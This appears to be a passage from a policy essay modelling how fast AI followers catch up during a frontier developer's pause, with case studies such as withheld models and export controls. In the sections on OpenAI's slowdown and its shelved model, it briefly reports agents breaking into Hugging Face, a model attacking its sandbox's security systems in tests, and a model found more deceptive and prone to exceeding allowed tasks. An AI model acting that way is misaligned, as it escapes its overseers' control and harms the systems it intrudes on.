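In the model, the gap closes gradually, so the calculation overestimates the leader's remaining lead if the follower steals the leader's weights. If *h* is 0.5 and the lag is eight months, a theft three months into a halt would eliminate the remaining 5.3 months of lead within days or weeks. The follower would then continue at its own speed.

The calculated time to parity can be too long or too short if the follower's compute grows faster or slower than assumed. With an eight-month lag and *h* at 0.7, the follower reaches parity after 9.5 months. It would need only about 8 months if its compute started to triple each year instead of doubling, and about 13 if its supply of chips stopped growing when the pause began. The leader's chip purchases don't affect these times during a full halt, but they matter a great deal once the leader resumes development.

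The calculation is too pessimistic when it leaves out unreleased models. In the spring of 2026, the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compared Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Kimi scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index, so the gap appeared to be under two months. A commenter replied that Anthropic already had Mythos Preview internally in February, and put the true gap at about six months. At *h* = 0.5, a two-month gap closes after 2.8 months and a six-month gap after 8.3.

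The hidden part of a lead also lasts longer than the model suggests, because followers can't distil an unreleased model.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The model treats the leader's normal speed as fixed, but in 2026 it was rising, partly because developers were using AI to do more of their research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring this. The main finding of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

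The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

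METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, followers could also copy its methods of using AI for research.

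According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time. People still did almost all the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July.

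None of these figures translates directly into faster progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that each researcher's output had at least doubled, if the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

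In the catch-up model, this acceleration has two opposite effects. The first is to make the leader's current lead harder to close than it looks. If the leader has doubled its speed and the follower has not, a four-month lag represents eight months of work at the old pace. The time to parity also doubles, from 5.5 months to 11 if *h* is 0.5. The trend lines that scaling01 fitted to ECI scores in July show such a difference in speed for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was gaining 14.3, about the same as the followers Moonshot and Z.ai.

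But followers can also use AI for research, which raises *h* during the pause. With an eight-month lag, a follower whose own speed doubled from 0.5 to 1 at the start of a halt would catch up after 6.5 months instead of 11. That is shorter than the lag, which can't happen in the basic model.

Followers would probably benefit less from using AI than the leaders have. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would struggle to match that, and Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu each have less than a tenth of OpenAI's. Still, anyone with a good model can get some of the benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers in early 2026 how much more value they created by using AI. The median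 answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, though METR warns that there are reasons to doubt self-reported gains this large.

The length of the pause determines which effect is larger. The leader's recent acceleration is already part of the starting gap, whereas the followers' gains would build up month by month. So a short pause is probably safer than the basic model implies, and a long one is probably riskier.

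The acceleration also changes how much capability a month of lead represents. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks to further acceleration. If they are right, a three-month lead in 2027 could represent a much larger difference in capability than it did in 2025. Letting a careless follower get ahead would then be more dangerous, but the leader would also have more to gain from stopping before the acceleration went further.

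### What happens when the leader resumes

A leader that pauses may later recover some of the progress it gives up. If its researchers keep looking for better methods and it keeps buying chips during the pause, it can use the new chips and any better methods they found as soon as it resumes. The size of the resulting jump would depend on which activities the leader stopped.

At the growth rates used above, training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve three- to sixfold, so compute accounts for 47% to 59% of the growth in effective compute. As a rough estimate, a leader that halted all its research but kept buying chips at the usual rate could therefore make up about half of the missed progress when the pause ended. A leader that halted only training could make up nearly all of it, if its researchers could do without the results of new large runs.

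A six-month halt with an eight-month lag and *h* at 0.5 reduces the lead to 3 months. If the leader stored up half the progress it missed, it could regain a lead of about 6 months. If it stored up all of it, the lead would be about 9 months, longer than before the pause, because the follower had less to borrow during the halt. The leader would not regain this ground on the first day, however. If its first new training run took three months, the lead would shrink to about one month before the new model was ready.

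In this model, a leader that resumes at full speed before the follower catches up will slowly regain its old lead, even without stored-up progress, because a follower that is close behind has little to borrow. In the same example, the leader would need about 11 months to regain half of its lost lead, going from 3 months ahead to 5.5.

A jump has the disadvantage of making progress abrupt. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2023, in response to proposals such as that year's open letter. She pointed out that such proposals usually didn't restrict hardware research. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause and 256 times after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use this *hardware overhang*, and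 capabilities might increase suddenly.

She considers such leaps the main source of danger from badly aligned AI. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can find out what goes wrong, fix it, and use well-tested models to help align the next ones. After a leap, they have much less time for this work and may not get a second chance.

Belrose also connects the problem to followers. She expects AI in countries outside the pause to keep improving, though somewhat more slowly. Their progress sets a deadline for ending the pause, and political pressure to end it grows as the deadline approaches. That pressure would make it hard for a government to lift the restrictions gradually, although a gradual end is the obvious way to prevent a leap.

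One reply is that her figures are for pauses of a decade or more. At the same rate, chips become only about 15% more cost-effective in six months and 32% in a year. This reply addresses improvements in chips but not growth in the number of chips a developer has. If a leader's compute normally grows fivefold a year, six months of continued buying would more than double it.

Defenders of a pause can also reply that developers would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, and that chipmakers would then invest less. This is probably true of a long, strict pause covering most of the industry. It is less convincing for a partial pause of a few months, because developers order chips well in advance and also need them to serve customers, and followers would keep buying them.

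OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a company would move its chips to other work during a partial pause. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% within a week, but the computing power used for other models rose by enough to offset about 85% of that fall. A pause that covers only the strongest models may therefore slow a company much less than it appears to, since researchers can test ideas on weaker models and apply them later. Keeping the jump small would require rules about how the freed chips are used, such as reserving them for safety experiments or for customers.

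The most practical reply is to end the pause in steps, for example by raising the limit on the largest training run on a fixed schedule. Belrose accepts that this would help, but doubts that governments would manage it under pressure. The catch-up model suggests that governments would have some room to lift the limits gradually. In the example, the leader has a 3-month lead left after the six-month halt, and could keep it while developing at about 69% of its normal speed. If the leader waited until the follower drew level, it could keep pace at half its normal speed, but its lead would be gone.

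Even so, storing up more progress makes it easier for the leader to regain its lead, but it also increases the step between its last tested model and its next one. Pacing makes that step smaller because the leader keeps training and testing intermediate models, but it gives researchers less time to study each model than a full halt would.

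## Comparing the estimate with times when developers held back

No leading AI developer has stopped training for long while its competitors carried on, so nobody can check the catch-up model against a real pause. The closest evidence comes from models that a developer withheld, delayed or had to withdraw. The company's research continued in most of these cases, but they can still show how long other developers took to reach the same level and whether those developers needed the withheld model to get there.

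### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but published only its smallest version. The company worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

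By then, other people had built their own models. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates of Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, a replica of the same size as GPT-2. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia described a language model more than five times as large as GPT-2.

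Gokaslan and Cohen did not have the withheld weights, but OpenAI's paper described the model's design and how the company had collected the training data. Replicating GPT-2 therefore took mostly money and engineering. Their six months measure how quickly outsiders with modest means can follow a published method. Outsiders needed about as long to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and o1.

OpenAI kept its lead despite the staged release of GPT-2 because its researchers kept working. In 2020 they presented GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. If OpenAI had also stopped its research, the replicas of GPT-2 would have matched its best model.

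### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He expected other models to have such abilities before long.

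Within the month, OpenAI had a model with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared later in April, also finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview also solved the institute's six longest narrow tasks in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the testers removed the token limit.

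OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Mythos Preview was announced, so it can hardly have learned much from that model. The two companies were already close in capability. If a developer withholds a model while a rival is a few weeks behind, it gives defenders only that much extra time, unless the rival also holds back.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept improving the withheld model. By May, UK AISI had tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It came with safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

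Open-weight models took longer to catch up, and the date depends on what counts as a match. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. That is not clearly worse than Mythos Preview's three in ten, because if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour would still occur about 29% of the time. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, which puts it near Opus 4.6, and it was far behind in writing exploits. By then, UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the attack, so the ability was no longer rare.

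The first clear match for Mythos Preview was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI found comparable to the newer Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so the catch-up time was 6.5 months measured to the launch, or almost seven measured to the promised date for the weights. Lambert thinks an earlier open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had already crossed the same threshold. It was announced in August, but its lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index makes a match that early doubtful.

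Moonshot could not have sent questions to Mythos Preview through an ordinary customer account, but it could have sent them to Fable 5, which was on sale for almost four months before K3.1 Pro came out. The restriction therefore postponed any distillation from this class of model by nine weeks, though Anthropic's later releases may still have contributed to the October match.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

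On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order took Fable 5 offline altogether. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic made several security promises. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned on 1 July, so the withdrawal lasted 19 days.

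Moonshot released Kimi K3 15 days later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that K3 typically matched or trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks, though he also noticed some brittleness. The withdrawal can't have caused this result, because Moonshot had been building the model for months.

The episode is more useful as a small experiment in cutting off distillation. Fable 5 was public for 18 of the 37 days between its launch and the release of Kimi K3, three in June and 15 in July, which is why people disagree about how long Moonshot had access to it. If half of a follower's progress is borrowed and the withdrawal stopped all borrowing for the other 19 days, the follower would have lost about ten days of progress. The real loss was probably smaller, because older Claude models were still on sale. No benchmark is precise enough to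 detect a delay that short.

The order may also have slowed the leader. Most restrictions on release leave a company's staff free to use the new model, but this one took it away from some of the people doing the research. Lifland's forecasts suggest that each day of such a restriction sets progress back far more than a day's delay in training does. Still, 19 days is too short for the effect to show in later releases.

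### The slack period of August 2026

In August, the leading American companies seemed to slow down together. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared this to a caution flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. But he pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement and listed less flattering explanations than safety. They might have wanted to keep competitors out or to cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run short of compute.

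OpenAI's account of its own slowdown is the most detailed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and there were early signs that its next model, Astra, was exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI first disclosed those signs on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier developer has publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

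The company held back several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

- Right after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August.
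- On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

This is the closest any leader has come to the halt in the catch-up model, but it was short and far from complete. OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale and moved much of the freed compute to other models. Some of the slowdown outlasted the pause because the new monitoring uses extra compute, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, which leaves less for research.

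OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet, extend its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The improvement can't all be due to the pause, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects.

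If every leader had stopped completely for two weeks, the model predicts that the followers' lag would have shrunk by about two weeks. The lag on Raschka's index fell between July and October, from 95 days when Kimi K3's weights came out to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A partial slowdown lasting a few weeks could explain only part of that 31-day drop. The index had also moved by similar amounts between earlier releases, when nobody was pausing.

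Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot's October model even scored higher than the delayed model, released as GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis's widely used Intelligence Index. It did so 77 days after OpenAI first warned about Astra. Moonshot had little time to train on Astra's answers, since Astra was still unreleased on 1 September. But Chinese models look strongest on this index. In hacking, the reason for the delay, UK AISI's comparison puts K3.1 Pro at the level of a June model, while OpenAI rated Astra well above GPT-5.6 Sol, its July flagship.

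The slack period is also weak evidence of how followers would behave in a longer pause. A follower that decided in August to exploit the leaders' hesitation could not have finished a large training run before OpenAI resumed. It would also have had to guess that the slowdown would last, since no leader had promised this.

### The model OpenAI never released

OpenAI held back again a few weeks later. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

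OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the middle of November, so its customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a better model. Anthropic took the lead during that time by releasing Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

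Nobody can say when others matched GPT-6.1 Astra, because it has no public scores. Competitors could not have learned from its answers either. The case shows that a company can cancel a finished model and return to the frontier within weeks, as long as it keeps developing the next one. It also shows that when a single company holds back, another leading developer benefits first. Anthropic had a model ready to take first place, while the best open-weight model was still about three months behind.

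### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have paused research for longer than any AI company has. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer genes. The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. Berg later wrote that all scientists observed the pause, and there are no well-known breaches.

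Some work did move once the rules were in force. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the American rules required a level of containment it could not get at home. The team still lost the race to Genentech, a young company that got bacteria to produce human insulin with synthetic DNA. The rules did not cover synthetic DNA, and that gap helped Genentech more than moving abroad helped the Harvard team.

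The US government ran a longer and more obviously partial pause from October 2014 to December 2017. It stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. It did not bind private funders or other countries.

There is little sign that American researchers moved abroad to continue, but related work already under way elsewhere went on, some of it with American funding. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health decided that experiments combining parts of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, so an American non-profit could continue to support them. Critics dispute that decision. As this case shows, a weakness of such pauses is that someone has to judge whether each project is covered.

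Neither case is a good guide to how AI followers would behave. In 1974 the field was small, most researchers depended on public grants, nobody was earning much from the technology yet, and some of the field's leading scientists were asking for the pause. AI companies rely mostly on private money and sell what they build, so a follower has much more to gain by continuing. The virus experiments had almost no commercial value, and a laboratory that continued them did not take customers or military power from those that stopped. Biologists also had no equivalent of distillation.

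The recombinant DNA moratorium counts against the claim that someone always defects. Scientists who competed hard to be first observed it for seven months without enforcement. But the request to stop went to every capable laboratory in the world, so the moratorium is a better precedent for the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter than for a pause by American companies alone.

### The observed times beside the calculated ones

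The catch-up model predicts that a follower reaches any given level after its usual lag, as long as the leader keeps working. The two hacking comparisons with Kimi K3.1 Pro are a fair test of this prediction because UK AISI published its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in July, before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed. For the comparison with Astra, the table uses the lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months that scaling01 found on the same index.

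For a full halt, the lag has to be multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5 if the follower makes 40% to 70% of its progress on its own. Times in the table are in months. Those for K3.1 Pro run to its launch, unless the range also includes the release of its weights.

| Model to match | Matched by | Observed | Calculated, leader working | Calculated, leader halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 | No earlier lag to use | No earlier lag to use |
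| Mythos Preview, hacking | GPT-5.5 | Under 1 | No earlier lag to use | No earlier lag to use |
| Mythos Preview, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6.5–7 | 4–7 | 5–11 |
| Mythos 5, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 | 4–7 | 5–11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.5 from the first warning | 1.2–1.6 | 1.5–2.5 |

Both hacking results fall within the range calculated for a working leader. The time for Mythos Preview is near the top of that range, partly because K3.1 Pro matched a newer model and so probably surpassed Mythos Preview. The time for Astra is longer than calculated, but it starts when OpenAI first described the model. Counting from the public release, as scaling01 did, would make it shorter and closer to the calculated lag.

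The agreement supports the model's starting lags but not its figures for a halt. Between April and October, followers could learn from a steady supply of new American models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1. A real halt would have ended that supply, and Moonshot might have needed several months longer to match Mythos Preview. Or it might have needed less time, if the halt had persuaded investors to give it more money or American researchers to join it. None of the AI cases lasted long enough for either effect to appear.

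## Choosing measures that slow the spread during a pause

A leader that pauses can also try to slow its followers. Chip controls limit the progress followers make on their own, while account checks, secrecy and better security limit what they can get from the leader. A government or company can adopt any of these measures without pausing, but they are more useful during a pause, because each month they delay a follower gives the leader another month to use.

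### Chip export controls

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. The American controls on AI cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. Until November 2026, they applied to selling a chip but not to renting it out over the internet, which left a large gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

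The US Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains its main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power.
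- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 750 of them would need about five months to do the same amount of computation. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but that suits experiments better than one large training run.

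Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, adds that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027 and that the company has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tencent has also said that its next model will be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

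This evidence is early, and much of it comes from unnamed people describing what they expect. Companies also have reasons to blame a foreign government for delays that have several causes. Moonshot is already renting more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips, so it may not lose as much as it fears.

Controls also work only as well as the government enforces them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. In a report on how China obtains chips and models, the House Select Committee on the CCP blames gaps in both policy and enforcement. Amodei has called for tighter chip controls and blocks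 on remote access. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22.

American policy has not always been consistent. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, with a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, argued in a BIS statement that such sales would strengthen American technology. By late April Nvidia had sold no H200s there because the Chinese government had told companies not to buy them.

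The most common objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both sets of figures can be right, since Chinese suppliers can win a larger share of their home market while falling further behind the rest of the world. The objection matters little for a pause of a year or less, because new chip factories take longer than that to build. It matters more if a government expects to rely on controls for a decade.

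The controls also have drawbacks outside China. Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, warned that under an earlier, broader rule, countries with restricted access to American chips would turn to open-source AI, where China is the main contributor. The November rule formally cancelled most of the earlier one but restricts sales to some of the same countries, so the warning still applies to them.

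### Limits on distillation

A company that sells access to its model can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, looking for groups of accounts that send similar questions, limiting how much one customer can use, and hiding the model's reasoning. It can also share what it learns with competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

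These defences appear to be having some effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report published by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. But delaying one model doesn't always stop a follower from making progress. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times as large.

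Followers can also switch to distilling another company's models. 陳 reports that Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta as Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to distil. Protection against distillation is therefore only as good as that of the least careful company with a strong model. A single company that guards its model closely mostly protects its own lead, and slows followers much less than an industry-wide effort would.

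Nobody outside the companies can tell how much distillation gets through. In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that appeared to come from distillation campaigns, about twelve times the number it had reported in February. The increase could mean that followers were collecting more, that Anthropic had become better at detecting them, or both. If Leech is right that followers gain most by using leading models to judge their own models' answers, the most valuable use may also be the hardest to detect, because those requests look much like those of an ordinary customer who wants a second opinion.

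American law offers limited help. Fortune (2026) notes that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

Chinese critics object that the campaign treats a normal technique as theft. The Fudan article says distillation is widely accepted in the industry, which Anthropic does not dispute. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao sees the dispute as part of a broader shift in how countries govern and contest AI. But Chinese companies also have models to protect. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes reports that China's Commerce Ministry has discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. If both governments want to prevent distillation, it could be one of the easier subjects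 to agree on.

These defences subject honest customers to identity checks and usage limits, and show them less of how a model reached its answer. Hiding the model's reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to study. Still, tilmanr and Schaeffer have a good case for prioritising defences against distillation, since companies can act quickly without waiting for a treaty.

### How much lead the two controls could add

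Chip controls and distillation defences support each other. The Reuters review of Chinese documents warns that distillation could undercut chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on American models. Anthropic says chip controls also limit distillation, because a follower needs a certain amount of compute to distil a large model effectively.

The table below uses the earlier formulas to roughly estimate the combined effect. The follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, and its methods improve three- to sixfold a year. Its compute doubles each year unless controls stop the growth. The last column uses the catch-up model with an eight-month lag and treats everything the follower borrows as distillation.

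| Measures | Months for the follower to match a halted leader | Speed at which a leader keeps half its lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6–8 | 83–87% of normal |
| Distillation stops | 11–15 | 66–73% |
| Follower's compute stops growing | 8–13 | 57–66% |
| Both | 15–25 | 41–53% |

Stopping distillation helps more during a halt, because the follower immediately loses the savings from distillation. Chip controls help more if the leader merely slows down for several years, because their effect builds up over time. Together, the two measures add more months than the sum of their separate effects. These figures are upper limits, because no real measure would completely stop distillation or the growth of compute.

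Anthropic argues that closing both loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the leader's effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, an 11-fold gap amounts to a lead of only 8 to 11 months. But the gap would widen if American compute kept growing fivefold a year and Chinese compute only twofold. The lead would then be 12 to 15 months after one year and 15 to 19 months after two. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but a 24-month lead would probably also require much better methods. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker competitors, which is a reason to check its figures.

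This lead takes time to build and grows only while the leader keeps advancing, so anyone who wants a pause in early 2027 cannot count on having that lead.

In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported a more modest forecast in late November, that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be a large change from the three months that Raschka measured in December, but almost no change from the eight months that results on secret test questions suggested in the spring.

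Moonshot's own forecast allows a rough check. A follower's lag grows by a month for every month in which it releases nothing better, so its average lag is the lag on release day plus half the interval between releases. If the interval doubles from six months to twelve and each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as before, the average lag grows by three months. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce this increase.

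### Withholding models, securing weights and publishing less

Keeping the strongest model inside the company prevents customers from distilling it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview did this for nine weeks. But the company loses income from the model, and customers may switch to competitors. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays a CNBC report that the White House's June restrictions on American models might have helped Chinese competitors in this way.

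Withholding a model doesn't slow the company's own research unless the company also restricts internal use, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Outsiders also know less about a model that only employees can use, which is one reason to bring in outside evaluators as well.

A withheld model needs better protection against theft. The leading companies are at about level 3 on RAND's scale, and the highest levels would take years to reach. In the short term, a company can give fewer people and machines access to the weights. Meanwhile, the November rule abolished the export-control category that the January 2025 framework had created for the weights of certain AI models. The category would have done little against spies, who would ignore the licensing requirement, but it would have let the government control where companies send their weights. The government had already announced in May 2025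 that it would not enforce the framework, so abolishing the category may make little practical difference.

Publishing less research keeps followers from learning new methods by reading about them. By the earlier estimates, a leader whose secret methods are half a year ahead gains three or four more months before a follower with a tenth of its compute can match it. The gain is smaller if others soon discover the same methods or hire someone who knows them.

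Secrecy also keeps safety methods from the developers who most need them. Under a sensible policy, developers would publish work on testing, monitoring and alignment and withhold work that mainly makes models more capable, but many results improve both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and much more useful. Outsiders also find it harder to check a company's claims when the company removes the evidence, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's assessment.

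### Limits on open-weight releases

A leading developer can keep its weights private, and a government can forbid its companies to publish the weights of models above some level of dangerous capability. Either measure would stop followers from building on future American releases. But the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so American limits would do little to restrict them.

The American government could instead ban the use of Chinese models at home. In July, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cited an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had revived this idea after the release of Kimi K3. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and quotes Chinese experts who say a ban would not stop China's progress. They have a point, because although Chinese developers would lose some customers, people in other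 countries could still download the weights, and so could criminals in the United States. American companies that use these models because they are cheap would bear much of the cost.

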